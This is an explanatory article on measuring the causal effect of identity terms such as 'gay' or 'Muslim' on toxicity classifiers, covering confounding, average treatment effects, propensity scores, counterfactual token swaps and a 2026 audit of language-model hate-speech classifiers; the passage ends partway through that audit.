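# Measuring the causal effect of identity terms in text classifiers with average treatment effects and propensity weighting

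## Identity terms, confounding and the basic causal concepts

A text classifier sorts texts into categories or scores how well each text fits one. Toxicity classifiers detect abusive language. Website operators use them to decide which comments to remove or hold for review, and researchers use them to measure how much abuse a forum contains. The best known is Perspective API, which the Google subsidiary Jigsaw has offered for free since 2017. It gives a short text a score between 0 and 1, and users choose a threshold and treat any text that scores above it as toxic. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report that it handled up to 500 million requests a day and that developers also used it to clean training text for language models. The service will end on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but OpenAI, Amazon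 and others run similar services, and researchers increasingly prompt large language models to classify toxicity instead.

Text classifiers often score a text differently when it contains an identity term, a word or phrase that names a social group, such as "gay", "Black" or "Muslim". *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) reports a toxicity model that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2% likely. The two sentences differ in only one word, so that word must account for the whole difference in score.

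Real comments rarely come in such neat pairs. Suppose an operator finds that comments containing "gay" get higher scores on average than comments without it. Some of that difference may come from the word and some from the rest of the text, because people use the word more in some discussions than in others, and some discussions are more abusive than others. If the word itself raises the score, the classifier has a fault, but if the surrounding text is abusive, the classifier may be working correctly. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would happen if one thing changed and the rest did not, provides methods for separating the two effects.

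### How classifiers come to link the terms with toxicity

A toxicity classifier learns from examples that people have already labelled. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, 2017) is the classic account of what can go wrong. The group trained a neural network on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked each comment as toxic or not, with "toxic" meaning roughly rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of the discussion. Early versions of the model gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

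The training data explain much of this. The word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) reports the share of comments containing each term that raters marked as toxic, using the full collection of 159,686 comments. The share was 57.4% for the 868 comments containing "gay", 34.4% for "homosexual" and 13.1% for "black", compared with 9.6% for all comments. A model trained to match the raters' labels can do well on such data by treating the word "gay" as evidence of abuse. The network's design allowed it to use the surrounding words instead, but the full collection held only about 370 harmless comments containing "gay", which Dixon and colleagues argue was too few to force the model to distinguish harmless uses from abusive ones. "Atheist" and "feminist", by contrast, appeared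 about as often in toxic comments as in comments generally.

Dixon and colleagues also tested this explanation by retraining the model with 4,620 added passages from Wikipedia articles, which they could assume to be harmless. They chose passages containing the terms with the worst imbalance. They then filled sentence templates with a wide range of identity terms and compared how often each model flagged harmless sentences containing each term. The sum of the differences between terms was 29% smaller than in the original model. Adding 4,620 random Wikipedia passages instead did not reduce it at all. Since the amount of extra data was the same in both cases, this is fairly strong evidence that the imbalance causes the bias, though most of the variation between terms remained.

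It is harder to establish why the data are unbalanced. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists three possible causes: the mix of people who write online, the labellers' prejudices, and how comments were chosen for labelling. If labellers are prejudiced, human labels are a less reliable standard for judging the classifier, because an identity term may affect the label as well as the classifier's score.

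Newer data show a similar imbalance. In the training set of *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), 60.5% of the texts that target Black people are labelled toxic, against 24.7% of the texts with no target. The set holds about 298,000 texts, most of them labelled by machine. These figures group texts by whom they target, which is not quite the same as grouping them by the words they contain. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and concluded that the services frequently rely on group terms such as "black" to predict hate speech.

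### A worked example with 10,000 comments

A hypothetical forum illustrates the causal concepts. It has 10,000 comments, 2,000 in heated threads and 8,000 in ordinary ones. Some comments contain a particular identity term, and a classifier flags some comments as toxic.

| Type of thread | Comments with the term | Flagged | Comments without the term | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heated | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 1,000 | 600 (60%) |
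| Ordinary | 400 | 100 (25%) | 7,600 | 380 (5%) |
| All | 1,400 | 800 (57.1%) | 8,600 | 980 (11.4%) |

The *treatment* is the feature whose effect we want to measure, here the presence of the identity term. The word comes from medical trials and does not imply intent. The *context* is the rest of the text. Real contexts have many features, but this example represents the context by just one, the type of thread.

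Each comment has two *potential outcomes*: the classifier's decision if the comment contained the term, and its decision if the comment did not. Write them as Y(1) and Y(0). The forum's records contain only one of the two for any comment, since its author either used the term or left it out. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, accordingly treat the estimation of causal effects as a kind of missing-data problem. (With a classifier there is a tempting shortcut, which is to edit the comment and run the classifier again. That works better for some texts than for others.)

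The *average treatment effect*, or ATE, is the mean difference between the two potential outcomes over all texts in a population:

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where E stands for the average over the population. Here the population is all 10,000 comments. Other averages are possible, for instance over only those comments that contain the term, and they generally give different numbers.

The table shows that the classifier flags 57.1% of the comments with the term and 11.4% of those without it. This difference of 45.7 percentage points is the raw gap, E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0], where T = 1 for comments that contain the term and T = 0 for the others. Unlike the ATE, the raw gap compares two different sets of comments. Heated threads contain 71% of the comments with the term but only 12% of those without it, and the classifier flags comments in heated threads more often whether or not they contain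 the term.

The type of thread is therefore a *confounder*, something that affects both whether the term appears and the outcome. The remedy is to compare like with like. Within heated threads, the flag rate is 70% with the term and 60% without it, so the difference is 10 points. Within ordinary threads it is 25% against 5%, a difference of 20 points. Heated threads hold a fifth of all comments and ordinary threads the other four fifths, so the average over all comments is

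0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 18 points.

The classifier would flag 34% of comments if they all contained the term and 16% if none did. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives the same answer. Rosenbaum and Rubin call this kind of calculation direct adjustment and prove that it gives the ATE without bias when the weights are the population shares and certain conditions hold.

The raw gap is therefore two and a half times the effect. It is also larger than the effect in either type of thread, so it can't be an average of the two effects, 10 and 20 points. The remaining 27.7 points arise because the term is unevenly spread across threads. Heated threads supply 71% of the comments with the term instead of 20%, which raises the flag rate for those comments from 34% to 57.1% and adds 23.1 points to the gap. Heated threads supply only 12% of the comments without the term, which lowers the flag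 rate for those comments from 16% to 11.4% and adds another 4.6 points.

A classifier whose output did not depend on the term would also show a raw gap. If it flagged 60% of heated comments and 5% of ordinary comments regardless of the wording, it would flag 44.3% of comments with the term and 11.4% of those without. The raw gap would be 32.9 points, although the term's causal effect would be zero. An auditor who had only the raw gap would wrongly conclude that the classifier was biased.

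Two more definitions complete the set. The *propensity score* is the probability that the term appears, given the context:

e(x) = P(T = 1 | X = x)

where X is the context. In heated threads it is 1,000 out of 2,000, or 0.5, and in ordinary threads it is 400 out of 8,000, or 0.05. With just two kinds of context the score adds nothing to the table above. Its value lies in realistic cases, where a context has thousands of features and hardly any two comments match on all of them. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that texts need not match on every feature. If adjusting for the whole context is enough to remove confounding, then adjusting for the propensity score alone is also enough, and it is one number per text. Matching and grouping texts by the score both build on this result, and so does weighting, whose arithmetic comes later.

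*Overlap* means that texts with and without the term both occur in every kind of context, so the propensity score is always strictly between 0 and 1. The example satisfies this condition, but the estimate of how the classifier treats the term in ordinary threads, which carry 80% of the weight in the final average, relies on only 400 comments. If nobody had used the term in an ordinary thread, there would be no 25% to compare with the 5%, and we could not estimate the forum's ATE from the data.

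The 18-point figure is the effect of the term only if the type of thread is the only confounder. If people who use the term in heated threads also write angrier comments than others in the same threads, then some of the 10-point difference there is due to the anger. The assumption that no such difference remains is called *unconfoundedness*, and we cannot verify it from the table.

The forum is invented, but real audits have found its central feature. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran four large language models as hate-speech classifiers on HateCheck, a published suite of test sentences about seven groups. The models wrongly flagged harmless sentences about some groups more than others, but those differences largely disappeared when Wang and Song compared only sentences that were identical except for the group's name. Most of the gap came from reclaimed slurs,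 insults that members of a group have taken over for their own use, which the suite includes for only some of the groups. In the matched comparison, two of the four models still missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about the other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. For these newer classifiers, the more worrying effect of an identity term may therefore be that abuse goes unflagged, the reverse of the "I am a gay man" problem, although sentences built from templates are a limited guide to what people write on forums.

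### Where the tools come from

Rosenbaum and Rubin wrote for researchers who study treatments that aren't assigned at random. In a randomised trial, the experimenter sets each unit's chance of treatment and therefore knows it. Outside a trial, the analyst has to estimate that chance from the available records, which may not contain enough information. The same problem applies to forum comments, because commenters choose their own words.

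A separate line of work applied causal reasoning to algorithmic fairness. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) call a prediction about a person counterfactually fair if its distribution would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. They use Judea Pearl's causal models, in which changing one variable also changes whatever depends on it. In one of their examples, a car insurer charges more for red cars, which members of one race prefer, although they drive no worse than anyone else. The insurer never asks about race, but its prices are still unfair because changing a person's race would change the likely colour of their car and therefore their premium.

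Garg and colleagues applied a narrower form of this idea to text. They change only the words, not people's identities. A classifier passes their test if swapping one identity term for another never changes its score by more than a small fixed amount. This is stricter than requiring a small ATE because it applies to every text, whereas an ATE can be small when large effects in opposite directions cancel out.

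Meanwhile, social scientists had begun to use text to deal with confounders. Keith, Jensen and O'Connor (2020), in *Text and Causal Inference*, collected a dozen such papers, the earliest from 2016. In one, Kıcıman and colleagues studied how drinking affects students' success at college. Because they couldn't assign students to drink, they used the Twitter posts of about 63,000 students to compare those who mentioned alcohol with others whose earlier posts gave them a similar propensity score. In another, Roberts and colleagues studied whether the perceived gender of an article's author affects how often other scholars cite it, adjusting for the article's topic. This problem is nearly the same as the forum example, with a signal of identity as the treatment and the subject matter as the confounder.

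The 2022 survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, by Feder, Keith and colleagues, covers studies that estimate effects from text and studies that use causal ideas to make language models more reliable. They wrote that the field still lacked shared definitions and benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues had already applied weighting to identity terms by then. They reweighted the training comments so that an identity term no longer predicted the toxic label, and cited Rosenbaum and Rubin's propensity score as a forerunner. But their weights depend on how common each label is among comments with a given term, not on how likely the term is in a given context, so they are used to retrain a classifier and not to estimate an ATE.

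## Defining the effect: what is changed, in which texts, and on what outcome

The forum's 18-point figure describes one change (the term present or absent), one outcome (the classifier's flags) and one population (all 10,000 comments). An analyst could instead change the comments in another way, count human judgements, or look only at comments that already contain the term. Each choice gives a different number, and people call all of them "the effect of the identity term". Feder and colleagues therefore have the analyst first specify the *estimand*, the exact quantity the study will estimate.

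### The treatment

The simplest treatment is the presence of a term, compared with its absence. Another is *substitution*, which replaces one term with another, as in "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight". The effect of substitution is the difference between the effects of adding each term. If adding "gay" to a set of texts raises the flag rate by 18 percentage points and adding "straight" to the same texts raises it by 15, then replacing "straight" with "gay" raises it by 3. If a classifier penalised every group term equally, substitution would have no effect, although texts that mentioned a group would still be flagged more often. Substitution suits questions about whether a classifier treats groups alike, while presence suits questions about how mentioning a group at all affects the flag rate.

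A study must also define what it means for the term to be absent. Deleting "gay" works in "I am a gay man" but leaves "I am gay" incomplete. *CFL* (2023), a paper on controlling attributes such as toxicity in generated text, instead replaces the word and averages the change in score over possible replacements, so the result depends on what the replacements are. It can also be unclear how much else should change along with the word. Feder and colleagues give the example of converting a text from American to British English, where "colors" should clearly become "colours" but it is less clear whether "congress" should become "parliament". Someone who replaces "Muslim" with "Christian" must similarly decide whether to change "mosque".

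The treatment may also be a fact about the author. An analyst might ask whether a moderation system treats comments by gay people differently. The word "gay" doesn't reliably identify those comments, because many comments containing it come from people who are not gay, and most comments by gay people don't mention being gay. Changing a person's identity is also hard to define, and researchers dispute whether identity can be a cause. Feder and colleagues avoid this difficulty by studying a signal of identity. In their example, forum users can display a male or female icon, and the forum's managers want to know whether the female icon reduces the "likes" a post receives. The managers could switch the icon without changing the text.

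A reader may perceive an identity that the writer did not intend to convey, or miss one that the writer did. Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, define a separate effect for each side:

effect of the writer's intent = E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]

effect of the reader's perception = E[Y | do(T̃ = 1)] − E[Y | do(T̃ = 0)]

T is what the writer intends, T̃ is what the reader perceives, and "do" means setting a variable by intervention instead of observing it. The two effects are provably equal if readers always perceive what writers intended, the text captures all the confounding, and overlap holds. Perfect agreement between writers and readers is a reasonable assumption for whether a review is positive, but it is less safe for identity, since a reader may take "queer" as an insult when the writer meant it as a self-description.

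Analysts often detect mentions of a group with a word list, which makes mistakes. "Black" may describe a car, and a comment may refer to a group without using any listed word. Pryzant and colleagues show that, after adjustment for the rest of the text, such mistakes shrink the estimated effect but don't reverse its sign, provided that the list does better than chance and the effect has the same sign in all texts. Suppose that in every context 10% of the comments the list picks out don't mention the group and 5% of the others do. The estimate is then 1 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 85% of the true effect, so a true effect of 18 points would be estimated as 15.3. These mistakes don't arise if the treatment is the word itself, because the list then defines the treatment. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, add that the effect of a word has a clear practical meaning, since writers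 can choose their words.

### The word alone or the decision to mention a group

A writer's decision to mention a group usually affects more than one word of the text. Someone who mentions gay people may then write about marriage, discrimination or religion. In the diagram below, an arrow means that one thing affects another.

```
topic ───► decision to mention ───► identity term ───► outcome
  │             the group                                 ▲
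  │                 │                                     │
  └─────────────────┴─────► rest of the text ─────────────┘
```

The writer's decision affects the outcome through the term and through the other words the writer chooses because of that decision. The *direct effect* is the effect of the term with all other words held fixed. The *total effect* is the effect of the decision through both routes.

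Adjusting for the whole context means comparing texts whose other words match. This removes the influence of the topic, as intended, but it also removes any effect that the decision to use an identity term has through the rest of the text, leaving only the direct effect. To estimate the total effect, an analyst would adjust for things that came before the decision, such as the topic of the thread, but not for the wording that followed from it.

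To illustrate the difference, suppose we sort the forum's 8,000 comments in ordinary threads by the tone of their other words.

| Tone of the other words | Comments with the term | Flagged | Comments without the term | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrelsome | 200 | 75 (37.5%) | 760 | 209 (27.5%) |
| Calm | 200 | 25 (12.5%) | 6,840 | 171 (2.5%) |
| All ordinary threads | 400 | 100 (25%) | 7,600 | 380 (5%) |

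Among comments with the same tone, the term raises the flag rate by 10 points, but the overall difference between comments with and without the term is 20 points. The other 10 points arise because half of the comments with the term are quarrelsome, compared with a tenth of those without it, and the flag rate is 25 points higher for quarrelsome comments (0.4 × 25 = 10). If mentioning the group leads people to write more quarrelsome comments, the total effect of mentioning it is 20 points, with 10 direct and 10 indirect, through tone. *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!* (2024) uses the same kind of split to remove bias from toxicity detectors.

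But perhaps quarrelsome people bring up the group more often. Tone would then be a confounder, and the total effect of the decision would also be 10 points. The table is the same in both cases, so an analyst has to know or assume whether the tone or the decision came first.

The direct effect is the natural measure of whether the classifier mishandles a word, but it can miss a burden on people who write about a group. A classifier might give "gay" no weight and still penalise harmless words that often accompany it, such as "homophobic" or "slur". The direct effect of "gay" would then be zero, yet people who discussed gay people would have more comments flagged.

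Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, draw a similar line. Their *isolated effect* is

E[Y(1, X*) − Y(0, X*)]

where X* is the rest of the text, drawn from the same distribution whether or not the term is present. Their *natural effect* lets texts with and without the term keep their own typical surroundings. In the forum it would be the raw gap of 45.7 points. That is a genuine causal effect, but of handing a reader a random comment from one pile instead of the other. It is broader than the total effect of the decision because it also includes the influence of the thread.

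Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, distinguish wording that depends only on the treatment from wording that depends only on other things, such as the topic, and wording that depends on both. Their estimand is the effect of changing only the first kind. Wording that depends on both, such as complaints that a writer would phrase differently for a restaurant than for a book, stays fixed, so the estimand excludes its influence. Gui and Veitch call this a reasonable reading of "the effect", though not the only one.

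Researchers who run experiments still have to choose which change in the text to study. They can usually randomise which text a person reads but not a single feature within it, according to *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018). Generating the texts by machine doesn't fully solve this, because steering a text towards one feature may change others as well (*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, 2026).

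### The outcome

If the outcome is the classifier's score and the analyst can still run the classifier, the missing-data problem largely goes away. The score is a function of the text, f(T, X), so the analyst can score a comment with the term and without it and take the difference:

f(1, x) − f(0, x)

Running the classifier on a text with and without the identity term reveals both potential outcomes, so no propensity score is needed. Confounders outside the text don't matter if the classifier reads only the text. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to reward models, which score language models' answers during training. *CausaLM* (2020) leaves the text unchanged and alters the classifier's internal representation of it so that the concept under study no longer contributes.

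Querying the classifier in this way measures the direct effect but not the total effect of a decision to mention a group, because editing one word does not show what else the author would have written. The analyst also has to choose which score to use. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022) tested a classifier that gives separate scores for toxicity, insults and identity attacks. In neutral contexts, its toxicity and insult scores were highly sensitive to mentions of every group tested except women and disabled people. Its identity-attack score did react to mentions of women, which an audit of the toxicity score alone would have missed.

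Weighting is useful when the outcome is a human label, because annotators normally judge a comment only as its author wrote it, so one of the two potential outcomes is missing. Researchers could pay annotators to label edited versions too, but this is expensive at scale. Lin and colleagues note that projects often assign annotators to texts at random, which prevents differences between annotators from confounding the result. Other features of the text can still confound it.

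Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, estimated such effects for CivilComments, a public collection of comments with toxicity labels. Adding "gay" raised the estimated probability of a toxic label by 22.3 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for "black", 9.9 for "white" and 0.1 for "guys". Yet comments containing "gay" were labelled toxic slightly less often (66%) than those containing "white" (67%) or "black" (69%). Bansal and Sharma suggest that the effects of "gay" and "black" may reflect annotators' bias. This is plausible, but adding "gay" can also turn a harmless phrase into an insult, and the adjustment may not have accounted for all the hostility in the surrounding text.

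A term's effect on the label can differ from its effect on the classifier's score. In a sample that Bansal and Sharma skewed to strengthen the misleading correlation, the word "kill" had an estimated effect of 15.8 points on the human label and 18.5 points on the score of a classifier trained in the ordinary way on the same data. This suggests that the classifier exaggerated a real effect. An audit of the score alone would have attributed all 18.5 points to the classifier.

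Analysts also need weighting or a similar method when they have only a log of past decisions. After Perspective API closes, for example, anyone studying its stored scores will have one score per comment and no way to get the score for the same comment with its identity term changed. Logs of moderators' decisions are harder to use, because those decisions may also depend on information outside the text, such as complaints from users or the author's earlier posts.

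An identity term is hard to add to or remove from some texts. A complaint about bus timetables has no natural place for "Muslim", and removing "gay" from an argument about gay marriage changes what the argument is about. A language model can rewrite the whole passage, but Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o also corrected typos without being asked. The difference in score then includes the effect of those corrections. Comparing human-written comments with and without the term avoids artificial sentences but requires stronger assumptions about confounding.

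### The population

The treatment and outcome still leave open which texts to average over. The ATE covers all of them. Two other common choices restrict the same average to part of the population:

ATT = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

ATU = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 0]

The *average treatment effect on the treated* (ATT) covers only texts that contain the term, and the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) covers only texts that don't. In the forum, where the type of thread again stands for the whole context, the effect is 10 points in heated threads and 20 in ordinary ones. The ATT, the ATU and the overall average treatment effect differ only in how much weight they give each type of thread.

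| Estimand | Comments it covers | Share in heated threads | Calculation | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATE | All 10,000 | 20% | 0.200 × 10 + 0.800 × 20 | 18.0 |
| ATT | 1,400 with the term | 71.4% | 0.714 × 10 + 0.286 × 20 | 12.9 |
| ATU | 8,600 without the term | 11.6% | 0.116 × 10 + 0.884 × 20 | 18.8 |

*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) gives an identity that can be used as a check. If π is the share of texts with the term, then ATE = π × ATT + (1 − π) × ATU. Here the ATE is 0.14 × 12.9 + 0.86 × 18.8, or about 18 points.

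The ATT measures the harm to people who already write about the group. The classifier flagged 800 of their 1,400 comments. Without the term it would have flagged 620, so the term accounts for 180 flags, or 12.9% of the comments. An operator needs this number to decide whether current users have a grievance. The ATU describes what would happen if the term appeared where people don't use it now. Adding it to the other 8,600 comments would raise the number of flags from 980 to 2,600. This is closer to the situation of someone considering mentioning their identity for the first time. Reber and colleagues warn that there is no general reason to expect the averages to agree. Two published fairness criteria, FACE and FACT, also differ in whether they use the ATE or the ATT.

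The ATE is most useful for comparing terms. Suppose a second term had the same effects as the first, 10 points in heated threads and 20 in ordinary ones, but people used it almost only in ordinary threads. Its ATT would be close to 20 points, against 12.9 for the first term, and an auditor might conclude that the classifier was harsher on the second group. The ATE is 18 points for both terms because it averages each term's effect over the same 10,000 comments. But many of those comments may be ones in which nobody would use either term.

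The ATT also needs a weaker assumption about the data. According to D'Amour and colleagues, it requires only that no kind of context makes the term certain to appear, since each text with the term needs a comparison text without it. If nobody had used the term in an ordinary thread, the forum's ATT could still be estimated, and it would be the 10 points from heated threads.

Published studies do not use the names of these averages consistently. *CFL*, for instance, uses "average treatment effect" for an average over only the sentences that contain the word, which is an ATT by the definitions above.

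## Swapping identity terms and querying the classifier

An analyst who can run the classifier can measure a term's effect by editing texts and scoring them again. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a list of identity terms, such as "gay", "straight", "Muslim" and "Christian".
2. Take each text that contains one of the terms and make a copy with another term in its place.
3. Run the classifier on both versions.
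4. Subtract one score from the other and average the differences over all the texts.

The list determines which groups the audit compares. In the last step, the analyst must also decide whether to keep the sign of each difference or only its size.

### The counterfactual token fairness gap

The best-known version of the procedure keeps only the size. Garg and colleagues call their measure the *counterfactual token fairness gap*. For a single text x it is

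gap(x) = E[ |f(x) − f(x′)| ], with x′ drawn evenly from Φ(x)

where f is the classifier's score and Φ(x) is the set of edited copies of x. A text with one identity term has one copy for each other term on the list. The gap for a whole dataset is the average over all texts that have at least one copy, so texts without any identity term don't count.

Their toxicity model gave "Some people are Jewish" a score of 0.28. The same sentence scored 0.98 with "gay", 0.46 with "Muslim", 0.04 with "Christian" and 0.02 with "straight". If these five terms were the only ones on the list, the absolute differences from the original score would be 0.70, 0.18, 0.24 and 0.26, and the gap for the sentence would be their average, 0.345.

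For the full measurement, Garg and colleagues trained neural networks on about 160,000 labelled Wikipedia comments and took 50 identity terms from the earlier study by Dixon and colleagues. They measured the gap on a private set of comments from another forum, where people used identity terms more often. They kept only comments of at most ten words or punctuation marks, because a swap is more likely to make sense in a short text. They also analysed harmless and toxic comments separately, since changing the target of an insult can change whether it is an insult. The table gives the gaps for the model before any attempt to make it fairer.

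| Texts | Terms swapped | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless forum comments | Main list of 35 | 0.140 |
| Harmless forum comments | Remaining terms | 0.091 |
| Toxic forum comments | Main list of 35 | 0.241 |
| Toxic forum comments | Remaining terms | 0.071 |
| Harmless template sentences | Main list of 35 | 0.180 |
| Toxic template sentences | Main list of 35 | 0.061 |

Swapping one term on the main list for another moved the score of a harmless comment by an average of 14 points out of 100. The gap was a third smaller for the remaining terms. Garg and colleagues had divided the terms at random, and the ordinary model did not use the division, so this difference comes only from which terms were on each list. Two auditors with different lists could therefore report quite different gaps for the same classifier. The figure for toxic templates is low probably because a blunt insult pushes the score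 close to 1 whichever group the sentence names.

Recent papers still use this measure. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) put 85 Dutch identity terms into 34 short templates and found a gap of 0.36 for harmless sentences and 0.11 for toxic ones. Among the harmless sentences, the gap ranged from 0.03 for age terms to 0.46 for ideology terms, with sexuality terms at 0.43. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) applies the same formula to classifiers of tabular records and calls it a common method.

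### Signed and absolute differences

An average treatment effect keeps the sign of each difference, so it can be much smaller than the gap. Suppose that replacing "straight" with "gay" raises the score of one text by 0.3 and lowers the score of another by 0.3. The average effect is zero, but the gap is 0.3. In general,

|average of the differences| ≤ average of the |differences|

and the two sides are equal only if no two differences have opposite signs. A gap of 0.140 is therefore compatible with a steady penalty of 14 points on one group, and equally with shifts that cancel out completely.

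A signed average also requires specifying the order of subtraction. The next table shows both measures for the five sentences above, comparing each sentence with the other four.

| Term in "Some people are …" | Score | Average signed difference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.98 | +0.780 | 0.780 |
| Muslim | 0.46 | +0.130 | 0.390 |
| Jewish | 0.28 | −0.095 | 0.345 |
| Christian | 0.04 | −0.395 | 0.405 |
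| straight | 0.02 | −0.420 | 0.420 |
| Average | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.468 |

The signed differences average to zero over all five terms for any classifier, because every pair of terms counts once in each direction, so they are informative only for one term at a time. The gap doesn't cancel out this way, but it also doesn't show who is worse off. It is larger for "straight" than for "Muslim", although the model treats "straight" as the most harmless of the five terms.

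Random variation also affects the two measures differently. If a classifier's score moves up or down by 0.05 whenever any word changes, the gap will be 0.05 even if identity terms have no special influence, and adding more texts won't reduce it. In a signed average, these movements tend to cancel as the number of texts grows. An auditor who reports the gap should therefore also swap some ordinary words, such as "tall" and "short", to see how large a gap they produce. With a prompted language model, scoring the same text twice is also worthwhile, since the answer may vary from run to run.

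Mentioning a group can affect the score even when the gap is zero. Garg and colleagues built one model that replaces every listed term with the same placeholder before scoring the text, so its gap is always zero. It gave both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.61, enough to flag either sentence at a threshold of 0.5.

### Causal ATE and its bound

An analyst can use a language model to generate replacements instead of choosing them from a list. *CFL* introduced a score of this kind, later named Causal ATE. The method hides a word, uses the language model to fill the blank with likely words, scores each new sentence, and subtracts the average from the original score. In one example, Perspective API gave 0.92 to a sentence that called people of one gender stupid. Two replacements for the gender word gave scores of 0.90 and 0.86, an average of 0.88, so the word's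 effect was 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04. Replacing "stupid" with "smart" or "beautiful" gave an average of 0.05, so the effect of "stupid" was 0.87.

The gender word's small effect, 0.04, mixes the effect of changing the group with the effect of not naming one, because only one of its two replacements named another gender. The sentence is also a poor test for bias, because the insult keeps the score high whatever the subject is. The same gender word might matter more in a harmless sentence.

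Madhavan and Wadhawan (2024), in *Causal ATE Mitigates Unintended Bias in Controlled Text Generation*, define the score for a word w as

ATE(w) = E[ f(s) − E[f(s′)] ], averaged over sentences s that contain w

where s′ is the sentence s with a replacement in place of w, and the inner average runs over the replacements. Despite its name, this is an ATT, because the outer average covers only sentences that already contain the word.

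Madhavan and Wadhawan prove that the score cannot exceed 0.25 for a "spurious correlate", a word that occurs alongside toxicity without causing it. The proof uses a very simple toxicity model. Each word has a rate, which is the share of sentences containing it that carry a toxic label, and a sentence's score is the highest rate among its words. The proof rests on two assumptions:

- The replacement has a lower rate than the highest-rated word in the rest of the sentence.
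- In every sentence labelled toxic, the rest of the sentence contains a word whose rate is at least as high as that of the identity term.

Call the identity term's rate p. A share p of the sentences containing the term are toxic. In these, some other word sets the score both before and after the replacement, so the effect is zero. In the remaining share, 1 − p, the replacement can lower the score by at most p. Therefore

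ATE(w) ≤ p × 0 + (1 − p) × p = p(1 − p) ≤ 0.25

and the limit of 0.25 applies when p is one half.

A model could stay within the bound and still make the "I am a gay man" mistake. Raters marked 57.4% of the Wikipedia comments containing "gay" as toxic, so the limit is 0.574 × 0.426, or about 0.245. Suppose the highest-rated other word in each harmless comment has a rate of 0.10. The word "gay" then raises the score of each of these comments from 0.10 to 0.574, a penalty of 47 points. The average effect is only 0.20, below the limit, because the toxic comments all contribute zero.

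The second assumption also presupposes much of what an audit should test, namely that a toxic sentence would still be toxic without the term. The proof covers only models that score a sentence by its most toxic word, so it does not apply to logistic regression or neural networks.

Madhavan and Wadhawan nevertheless tested classifiers of those kinds. They trained seven on a dataset of tweets and seven on a dataset of comments on news articles, and used the language model RoBERTa to suggest replacements. For the word "gay", logistic regression trained on the news comments gave a prediction of 0.470 and a Causal ATE score of 0.167. They interpret this drop of 0.303, and similar drops for other words, as a reduction in bias.

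Subtracting a word's effect from the classifier's prediction for that word does not measure a reduction in bias, because a prediction is a level and an effect is a difference between two levels. If a classifier gives every text a score of 0.3, its prediction for "gay" is 0.3 and the word's effect is zero. The subtraction would then show a bias reduction of 0.3 for a classifier that had no bias. One of the paper's results is similar. When trained on the tweets, a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many weak models, gave exactly the same prediction of 0.269 for "african", "black", "female", "gay" and "hispanic", probably because that is its default score. The five effects were between 0.003 and 0.033, but the reported reductions are around 0.25.

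In other cases the Causal ATE score is higher than the classifier's prediction. A neural network trained on the news comments had a prediction of 0.000 for "african" and a Causal ATE score of 0.160. Madhavan and Wadhawan suggest that such cases reflect overcorrection or a poorly fitted model, but if a lower number means less bias, the method has added bias here.

The score of 0.167 for "gay" is more useful when read as an effect. Sentences containing the word scored about 0.167 higher on average than the same sentences with RoBERTa's replacements, which is evidence that the classifier reacts to the word. This does not show whether Causal ATE reduces bias. Madhavan and Wadhawan propose scoring a sentence's toxicity from the effects of its words, for example by taking the largest. Testing this would require checking whether the new score flags fewer harmless sentences about gay people while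 catching as much abuse as before. Lower scores alone are not enough, since the new score has a different scale and would need a different threshold.

### An audit of language models in 2026

Sentences written for swapping identity terms can name any group and still sound natural. Wang and Song used 421 such templates from HateCheck to audit large language models. Each template has a version for each of the seven groups, and the correct answer is the same for every version. 325 templates are hateful and 96 are not. In September 2026, Wang and Song asked four models to classify every version and give a brief reason.

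| Model | Balanced accuracy on HateCheck | Hateful templates with a reversed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on the rest. A verdict counts as reversed if the model called a template hateful for some groups but not for others. All four models would pass an ordinary accuracy check, and the least accurate was also the most consistent. Reversals barely lower accuracy because most involve a mistake about only one or two of the seven groups.

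The reversal rate resembles the gap in that it ignores direction. To find out which groups lose, Wang and Song also calculated a signed measure for each group g:

excess error(g) = average over templates of (error for g − mean error for the other six groups)

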